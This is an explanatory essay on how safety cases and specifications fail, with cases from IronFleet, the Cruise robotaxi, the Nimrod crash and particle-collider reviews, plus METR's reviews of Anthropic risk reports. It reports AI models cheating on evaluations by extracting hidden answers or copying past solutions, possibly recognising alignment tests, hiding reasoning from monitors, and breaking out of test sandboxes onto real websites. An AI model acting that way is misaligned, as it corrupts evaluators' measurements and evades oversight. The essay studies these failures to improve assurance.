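IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request only once. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, so a server has to recognise repeats. IronFleet's software did this, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, the altered program still passed verification. A payment system with the same gap in its specification could pay a refund twice and still have a valid proof. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but didn't consider it a bug. They disagreed with Fonseca and colleagues about what users could expect, because they didn't think the guarantee included carrying out requests only once.

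Finding no bugs in the protocols is good evidence that proofs work where they apply, because Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. But the sample is small, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed. Most of the bugs it did find came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. For example, Chapar's design assumed a reliable network, but its code sent messages in a way that let the network lose or duplicate them.

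Sometimes the proof covers only a design, and programmers then write the code by hand. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes bugs in programs based on Raft, a widely used protocol with a formal specification. It concludes that such programs are only as reliable as their programmers' assumptions. This conclusion serves the company's commercial interest, but it agrees with the earlier study.

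### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at about 19 miles per hour and came to a stop with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

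The design specified that after hitting a pedestrian with its front, the taxi should make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side collision, which the software rated as less severe, it should move to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. If the software had recognised the collision as frontal, it would have chosen the right response.

The software was wrong about two facts. Just before the impact, the sensors used to locate the collision detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. The taxi was also already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for an acceptable place to stop. Correct information on either point would probably have kept the taxi still. Exponent calls the wrong position the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

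The specification was partly to blame, along with the misperception, because it let one uncertain estimate decide whether the taxi moved. The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before Cruise's remote staff could assess the situation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that it should have needed their permission, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit. The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this term means only a stable stop, which need not minimise risk. A check on the wheels, which were turning abnormally because of the trapped pedestrian, ended the dragging. Without that check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

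A more cautious specification would keep the car still after any collision that might involve a person, until somebody confirmed that it was safe to move. The car would sometimes block traffic after a harmless bump, and the company would have to weigh that against the risk of moving.

Ordinary driving would have been a slow way to discover the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles, which at those rates gives a 5% to 39% chance of meeting the problem at least once. Cruise recalled 950 units to change the software and said that a vehicle running the new version would have remained stationary in this collision.

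### How scoring rules change the evidence

The scoring rule determines what an AI model's behaviour in a test is evidence of. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public AI model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends greatly on how the evaluators score such attempts.

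| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

When an AI model cheats by looking up the answer, the test doesn't show whether it could have done the work. If it could have, the usual rule of counting cheating as failure understates its capability, and a developer's argument that it cannot complete a week-long research project looks stronger than it is. Counting cheating as success could overstate the model's capability and make the developer needlessly cautious. When METR discarded such attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If the developer claims instead that the model follows its instructions, the cheating is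 the most relevant result of the test, but a time horizon doesn't measure it.

The choice also affects comparisons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas the highest figure is more than ten times as large. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art.

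Benchmarks also have scoring errors. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. An AI model reads a problem's description and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change counts as correct. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faulty problems outside the audit.

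OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but by July it had audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and warns that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. According to Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, the most common fault is that the hidden tests check for requirements the task doesn't state. An AI model can then solve the problem as described but fail because, for example, it didn't give a function the name the tests require.

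Other faults raise scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some AI models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The software company Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the solution in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked access to the records and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

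These figures help with METR's problem. The retrieved solutions account for about 55 of the 87 percentage points, so the score would have dropped to about 32% if the AI model had been unable to solve any of those tasks by itself. It dropped by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer. Counting every such attempt as a failure would have greatly understated its ability. The same may or may not be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best way to find out would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

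Whether a scoring error makes a system look too safe depends on the claim it supports:

| Error | Effect on the result | Claim that looks too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct solutions | Measured skill is too low | The AI model cannot carry out a cyberattack |
| The AI model finds or remembers the answers | Measured skill is too high | The AI model is good enough to review code for security flaws |
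| The rule omits a kind of harm, such as repeated small refunds | Measured failure rate is too low | The refund agent stays within its limit |
| The rule counts legitimate refunds as unauthorised | Measured failure rate is too high | None, but the retailer may delay a safe launch or add unnecessary restrictions |

### Ways to find the errors

Engineers can look for specification errors before they write any code. In a hazard analysis, they list the harms they want to prevent and the actions that could cause them, then ask when each action would be dangerous. For example, it is dangerous for a taxi to pull over after a collision if somebody is under it, and for the refund tool to issue a refund to a customer who has already had nine that week. This method can uncover dangers too rare to show up in tests or road miles.

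The results of questioning a specification depend on what people do with the answers. The Ariane engineers identified the dangerous variable and then wrongly dismissed it. According to Koopman, some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the taxi to keep track of a pedestrian in such a collision. The Ariane board recommended that engineers write down every implicit assumption and check it against the conditions of use. It also recommended that reviewers from outside the project examine the substance of the arguments instead of just confirming that checks had taken place.

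Examples are useful because people often judge a case more reliably than they write a rule. The retailer's fraud investigators could mark several hundred past refunds as acceptable or unacceptable and see where the proposed rule disagrees with them. If the rule allows 9 of 40 known frauds, those 9 show what it is missing. If it also sends a third of honest customers to the review queue, it is too strict. Engineers can generate further cases with a library such as Hypothesis, which searches for inputs that break a property that should always hold. To test the property "nobody receives more than £100 in a week without approval", the library might try a refund of £60 followed by one of £50 in the same week and find the gap. But somebody has to think of that property first, and past refunds contain only the frauds that investigators recognised.

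Another check is to damage the system on purpose. The retailer could delete the line of code that limits the agent to the account of the logged-in customer, then run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification never required that protection. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. For three functions in IronFleet, it needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version that no longer recognised repeated requests but still passed verification. Their full set of tools detects 13 of the 16 bugs, though this probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere, because they designed the tools after studying those bugs. Damaging the system reveals only protections that engineers built but forgot to specify, so it would not reveal the lack of a weekly limit if the retailer had never considered one.

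The most common way to check a specification is to read it carefully, but careful readers can miss serious faults. OpenAI used human review to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, because an earlier benchmark had faults. OpenAI warned at the time that a faulty evaluation could lead it to overestimate or underestimate dangerous capabilities. In the audits of 2026, at least 16% of the problems that had passed the review turned out to have serious faults. A refund policy is easier to review than 500 programming problems, but this result is a good reason not to accept "two people have read it" as strong evidence.

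A second specification, written separately, can expose differences in what people want. The payments team and the fraud team could each write down what counts as an unauthorised refund, and a program could search for sessions that one rule allows and the other forbids. Each team must start from the need itself rather than from a shared document. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, so an error in it could have affected every version without causing any disagreement between them.

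AI models can now write formal specifications, so producing a second or third version takes little effort. But using the same AI model to write the specification, the code and the proof creates a new risk. It may interpret "large payment" as "large single refund" in all three, and the proof will succeed. Using AI models from different developers should reduce this risk, but their errors are correlated too, so agreement between them is fairly weak evidence that a specification is right. Disagreement is more useful because it gives the retailer a specific session to consider. If one version allows ten refunds of £99 and another sends the second refund to a member of staff, a person at the company has to decide which behaviour it wants.

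## How likely is it that the argument itself is wrong?

Reviewers can check a safety case's specification, tests and arithmetic and still overlook a mistake. The failure rate it gives therefore applies only if its argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for the chance that the argument is unsound.

Let X be the harmful event and A the statement that the argument is sound. The event can happen when the argument is sound or when it is unsound, and these possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

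P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that X and A are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X given A, written P(X | A). Treating the second term in the same way gives

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A risk report supplies only P(X | A). In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is

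10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a flaw in the report rather than bad luck.

Suppose the retailer has improved its safeguards, and its calculation now gives 1 bad session in a million, ten times better than the claim requires. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, perhaps because some kind of forgery gets past every safeguard. The rate might then be 1 in 1,000, which is how often the AI model attempted something unauthorised in the original tree. The average is

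0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 5/100,000

or five times the claimed limit. Nobody will observe this rate, because it averages two very different possibilities. The agent will cause either about 1 bad session a month or about 1,000. The retailer's claim is probably true, but almost all of the expected loss comes from the case in which it is false.

Lowering the calculated rate further would hardly help, since even a calculated rate of zero leaves the average at 5 in 100,000. The retailer could instead try to get the chance of a flaw below 0.9%, which would bring the average within the limit, or add a check that doesn't depend on the rest of the argument. If that check kept the rate to 10 in 100,000 when everything else failed, the average would fall to about 0.6 in 100,000.

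Stricter claims, such as Buhl and colleagues' yearly limit of 1 in 10 million for a mass-casualty event, are much harder to defend. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the developer must also show that the event's yearly probability would be below 1 in 100,000 even if the argument were flawed. That requires a second argument that doesn't depend on whatever was wrong with the first.

### Theory, analytical model and calculation

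To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, the analytical model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculation produces the number. A theory or analytical model needs only to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most problems about falling objects but not for the orbits of electrons. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the analytical model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

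P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The last term stands alone because people can do a sum correctly whether or not it describes anything real.

Calculations, models and theories have all failed in practice. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because it left out the extra heat from radioactivity, which nobody then knew about.

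The retailer might be 99% confident in its general assumptions about fraud, 97% confident that multiplying the three failure rates describes its safeguards properly, and 99% confident in its scripts. Multiplying these gives 95%, which leaves the 5% chance of a flaw. On these invented figures, the retailer should look hardest at how the safeguards fail together, because that is part of the analytical model, where its confidence is lowest. However, this three-part division doesn't cover the specification separately. A retailer that counts ten £99 refunds for one television as ten good sessions may have an adequate theory, an adequate analytical model and a correct sum, and still be answering the wrong question. A reviewer of a safety case should treat a wrong specification as a fourth way for the argument to fail.

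### How often do people make such mistakes?

Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments. Ord and colleagues collected figures from other kinds of work.

| Work checked | Share with errors | Main difficulty in applying it to safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Journals retracted about 0.006%; an estimated 0.1% to 1% if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones | Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, and some retractions are for misconduct |
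| Drug doses in hospitals | About 1% to 2% | The arithmetic is simple, but staff have little time to check it |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% | Most were rounding or copying errors, which may not affect the conclusion |
| Spreadsheets in real use | About 88% | One small error in a large spreadsheet may be enough to count |

These figures range from well under 1% to 88% because they count different things. To use the formula, we need the chance of an error serious enough to break the argument, which none of the four figures measures directly. The retraction estimate comes closest, since journals normally retract a paper only for a serious flaw, but it covers published biomedical research. A company's safety case may get less outside scrutiny than a journal article, and its writers usually want to release the product. The figures are therefore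 good evidence that careful people often make mistakes, but they give little support for any particular percentage.

Longer arguments have more places for errors. If a safety case has 30 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 26%. At 0.1% a step, it is 3%. Ord and colleagues make a similar calculation for a 1999 study of whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, might turn the Earth into "strange matter". The study took about 30 steps to reach a risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the reported risk.

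The collider's safety argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the observation that cosmic rays have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years without destroying the ones we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find their own planet intact, even if such collisions destroy most planets, because nobody is left on the others to notice. They corrected the argument and calculated a yearly risk below one in a trillion, so the conclusion still held. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

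### Does doubt always make the risk higher, and does it ever end?

A flaw in the argument could mean the system is safer than calculated. Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, uncertainty about the argument can raise or lower the estimate. But a calculated risk of one in a billion can fall only slightly but rise a great deal, so averaging it with almost any other value will raise the estimate. For the same reason, doubt about an argument that disaster is nearly certain should lower the estimate.

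This answer works for the refund agent's calculated rate of 1 in a million. It would be weaker if the retailer had calculated a rate of 1 in 50 by assuming the worst at every step, because mistakes might then be about as likely to make the rate too high as too low. Ord and colleagues note that the correction matters little for a moderately high risk, where it might change 10% to 10.001%.

A second argument can make doubt small enough to accept, though never zero. This answers the other common objection, that doubt never ends because any supporting argument might also be wrong. Suppose the retailer has a second argument, based on a direct count of bad sessions in a trial with real customers, and it also has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are unsound is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the average rate falls to about 0.35 in 100,000, well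 within the limit. But if half of the flaws that break the first argument also break the second, the chance that both fail is 2.5% and the average is 2.6 in 100,000. The television fraud would break both arguments, because the calculation and the count use the same faulty definition of a bad session.

A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider combined several arguments, each covering the case in which the one before it fails. It first argued that any microscopic black holes the collider produced would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth would have made charged black holes too, so the planet's survival would show that these are harmless. If the black holes were stable and also lost their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter within the planet's lifetime, or black holes like them would already have destroyed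 certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the combination much stronger than any one argument, but still wanted further analysis because the stakes were so high.

More reviews don't necessarily provide independent checks. In 2007, a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider exploded during a test. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built some of the collider's magnets, admitting that four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces".

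Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's risk estimate of 1 in a billion, the 10% chance that they are right still raises the overall risk to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### The Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

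Engineers had left about 40% of the hazards they listed "open", meaning work on them was unfinished, and about another 30% unclassified. An open hazard is a branch of the tree with no argument beneath it. QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice, supported the work without checking it properly.

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than thirty years. People who believed that had little reason to treat the safety case as more than paperwork. Thirty years of flying provides evidence about common failures but little evidence about a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe, and the equipment for refuelling in the air was added later. In terms of the formula, the people who prepared the case were so confident of a low P(X) that they saw little need to examine A.

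Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focusing them on the main dangers, and renaming them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected this idea.

### Arguing for the answer you want

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight on independently written programs, thinks the method encourages such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could cause harm.

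The safety studies of particle colliders show how this can happen among very able people. According to Johnson, physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes, but two teams showed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider might. In 2003, a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs it, concluded that the black holes would evaporate harmlessly. After a leading physicist questioned the theory of evaporation in 2004, CERN commissioned the work that led to the 2008 study. The conclusion that colliders were safe stayed the same while the reasons for it kept changing. One of CERN's physicists called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", and all five members of CERN's later safety group worked in its own theory division.

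That remark is less damning than it sounds, because he thought the cosmic-ray evidence had already settled the question. Scientists are also right to replace a weak argument with a better one. Still, if no result would have led the reviewers to say the machine was dangerous, their conclusion that it was safe adds little to what they already believed.

Safety engineers reply to Leveson that a proper safety case starts with the search for harm that she recommends. In the process Feakins and colleagues describe, engineers list the hazards, try to remove or reduce them, and then write the argument from the results. Defenders of safety cases attribute "paper safety" to companies doing this badly. Their reply describes good practice fairly, but the Nimrod's engineers also had a list of hazards, and they needed somebody with the time, authority and motive to insist on finishing it.

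Clymer and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy: a second team writes a risk case arguing that the AI system is dangerous, and the decision-maker reads both cases. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend pairing a team that tries to assess the risk objectively with a team of devil's advocates. Feakins and colleagues object that the authorities rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. This is a reason to check why risk cases failed, but it isn't an argument against having an opposing team. The retailer could pay its fraud investigators to write the opposing case and reward them for each defeater that survives the other team's reply.

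Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a different doubt, specifically about AI developers. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. They say his complaint applies to the versions AI researchers have proposed, which mostly justify a finished system.

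Both sides want the same evidence, so they disagree mainly about whether writing a persuasive document helps people use it. A plain list of results would avoid the pressure to reach a favourable verdict, but somebody would still decide whether to release the system, and without a written argument outsiders couldn't see which assumptions that decision depended on. Greenblatt's worry is most serious when a developer has already announced a release date, because the document is then unlikely to change the decision.

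### Putting a number on confidence

The formula needs a value for P(not A), which several researchers have tried to calculate from the structure of a safety case. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the existing Assurance 2.0 method to an argument that an AI system cannot help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to give defensible numbers, though the attempt helped them improve the argument.

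Barrett and colleagues also propose using language models to estimate confidence in the claims at the bottom of the tree. Their procedure imitates the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. Anyone can rerun the procedure, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't make them accurate. Language models tend to share errors, so agreement between them may produce too much confidence.

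In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. The inventors had mostly supported their techniques with examples that gave plausible answers. Graydon and Holloway changed these examples and got implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should use such techniques to help decide whether to put a critical system into service until better evidence shows that they work.

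Two simple rules for combining confidence in separate claims can both mislead. Suppose the retailer averages its confidence over 20 claims, all of which must be true. If it has 99% confidence in 19 of them and 10% in the last, the average is still 95%, although the argument is probably broken. Multiplying avoids this problem, but the result depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. An argument with three steps at 95% each gets 86%. If an engineer divides each step into four and reviewers again give each one 95%, the same argument gets 54%. Reviewers should have more confidence in the smaller steps, but people who enter rough figures may not adjust them.

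The formula is still useful without an exact value for the chance of a flaw. The retailer only needs to know whether anyone can defend a figure below 0.9%, and the error rates from other fields make that doubtful for a single argument. A confidence figure can also show which doubt to investigate first. The figure becomes dangerous when a manager treats "95% confident" as a measurement and approves the release because it exceeds the 90% minimum.

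### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, and METR has published detailed reviews of three of them. It rated the main claims on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and how much it agreed, but did not combine these ratings into one number.

In the first report, from 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the AI model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic improved its report in response to the review before publishing it, and the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, including some new ones.

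METR disagreed most with the claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might act on a simple bad motive without writing about it, so monitors that read its reasoning could miss the motive. METR also rejected some of the evidence that the model's capabilities were weak. Anthropic had counted the model's susceptibility to malicious instructions hidden in text as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR saw almost no connection between the two.

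In early 2026, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees, but makes two major objections. One is that the model may have recognised the alignment tests, and that it continued to cheat on some tasks despite training to make it honest. The other is that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. METR recorded its view as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the assessment.

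One experiment in that report tested whether the AI model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment's method was flawed and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. METR became slightly less worried about this skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. That is the right response, because a mistake is evidence about how carefully the whole argument was made, whether it overstates or understates the danger.

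The third review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered part of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The tests Anthropic had used for this no longer distinguished between strong AI models, so it relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR points out that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same unanimous result as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%.

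Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR (2026) rated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it. One answer out of 16 matters little by itself, but contacting only the people who gave worrying answers is a larger problem because it can move the result in only one direction. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured them.

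METR also found two gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, such as biology, without arguing that automation would come to AI research first. It also looked only for full automation, even though AI systems that ran all the experiments under human direction could speed up progress dramatically.

METR considered the evidence in the report inadequate, yet agreed that the risk was very low. In the formula's terms, it thought that the argument was unsound but that P(X | not A) was very small. It based its view of the risk partly on its own tests, and partly on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating such research. That is reasonable, but Anthropic couldn't have had this evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

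These reviews cover one developer, and METR wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the third review. Anthropic didn't veto it or remove anything, and METR wants to end the arrangement. METR also saw internal material that ordinary readers couldn't check. Its findings are good evidence that competent risk reports contain significant flaws, but three reviews are too few to estimate how often a flaw would reverse the conclusion.

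A more serious mistake later came to light in the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, which METR had not reviewed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic corrected that assessment on 14 August. Its filters for dangerous biological content had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. Over eleven months, about 50,000 people had exchanged some 133 million messages with the models there. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so nobody reviewing flagged messages would have noticed the gap.

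Anthropic then had an AI model search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap caused real harm, but it changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The original argument failed because its writers never listed this route to the models, and checking the evidence for the routes they did list would not have revealed the omission.

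In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI models from "very low" to "low", after the incidents in which models broke out of cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of uncertainty. This closely follows the reasoning of Ord and colleagues that lower confidence in an argument raises the overall risk, even when the risk if the argument is sound stays the same.

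In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees with the higher rating and says he would have chosen it even if he had accepted every claim. He is less convinced that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. This is direct evidence against a step the argument needs, and it should count for more than a general worry that something may be missing.

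Anthropic also had one of its own AI models, Mythos 5, review a draft with access to internal messages and documents. The review, which took 24 minutes, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had entirely removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A model that can review so much internal material this quickly is useful for finding omissions, but Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, so its favourable remarks are weak evidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can order an outside review of the report but had not done so.

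## What happens to a safety case once the system is in use?

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its February risk ratings even though the AI models it had assessed had not changed. The company had learnt something new about how people could reach them, and its old argument no longer held. A safety case can also stop holding because the system changes, for example when a supplier replaces the AI model, or because the surroundings change. A new courier might send the retailer delivery records in a format that the refund agent misreads. Whoever signs the courier's contract is unlikely to remember a line about delivery records in a safety case that the board approved months earlier.

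In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that research was still needed on when and how to update a safety case after deployment. Engineers working on driverless cars had already made some progress on this question.

### Giving each assumption an alarm

UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, calls for developers to keep the safety case up to date while the vehicles are in use. It requires them to choose safety performance indicators rather than setting a crash rate that a vehicle must achieve. Koopman, the standard's main author, explains that each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The number of refunds a day, for example, becomes such an indicator only when someone writes down which value would cast doubt on which claim.

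Some indicators count harmful events, such as crashes. Others count events that tend to come before harm, such as a car's software losing track of a pedestrian. These earlier events are more frequent than crashes, so counting them can give an earlier warning.

Cârlan and colleagues adapted this approach to general-purpose AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They propose storing the argument in a form that software can check, with links between the claims and the data they depend on. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software identifies the claims that need review, and people decide what to do. They demonstrate the idea on the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues, which assumes that evaluators measured the AI system's full ability. A new prompting method that raises test scores would therefore be a reason to reopen the argument. Cârlan and colleagues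 caution that getting the first version right still matters most, particularly for severe harms, where a developer can't wait for a catastrophe to find out that its estimate was too low.

To maintain its own case, the retailer would go through the tree one assumption at a time. Each assumption needs a measurement, a threshold for action, an action chosen in advance, and a responsible person. The figures here are invented.

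| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Person responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The live AI model is the one the company tested | Version and number format, checked daily | Any change | Head of engineering | Return to the old version, or cut the refund limit to £20 until staff have repeated the tests |
| The agent has no other way to move money | Its permissions, compared nightly with the list in the case | Any difference | Head of security | Remove the new permission |
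| Staff notice at least 80% of the bad refunds that reach them | Catches among 50 planted refunds a month | Fewer than 35 | Head of payments | Hold all refunds above £50 for a second reviewer |
| Real customers resemble the test customers | Share of sessions on subjects that the tests left out | More than 2% | Head of testing | Send those sessions to staff and extend the tests |

The threshold for staff is 35 rather than 40 to allow for chance. Staff who catch 80% of bad refunds in the long run will catch fewer than 40 out of 50 in about four months out of ten, but fewer than 35 in only 3% of months.

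After taking the action, the person responsible has to find out what went wrong and change the system or the argument. Someone else then reviews the new version before the retailer lifts the temporary limits. Changing an alarm's threshold should need the same approval as changing the claim, because it is the easiest way to silence the alarm.

### How many failures should reopen the case?

The top claim, which allows 10 failures a month, needs an indicator too. Reopening the case at the eleventh failure would be hasty, because an agent with a true rate of exactly 10 per million has 11 or more failures in about 42% of months.

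If failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur by chance. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly k failures in a month is

e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

With λ = 10, the probability of 16 or more failures in a month is 4.9%. So if the retailer noticed every failure, it could reopen the safety case after any month with 16 or more, and an agent exactly at its limit would cause a false alarm in about one month in twenty.

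The retailer won't notice every failure. Some customers never report a missing payment, and a stranger who learns somebody's address has no reason to report it. If the retailer detects a share d of failures, it will see an average of only 10d a month from an agent at its limit. The table gives the lowest alarm threshold that such an agent would reach in at most 5% of months, and the chance of an alarm in any one month if the true failure rate has doubled to 20 per million.

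| Share of failures noticed | Average number observed at the limit | Reopen the case at | Chance of noticing a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
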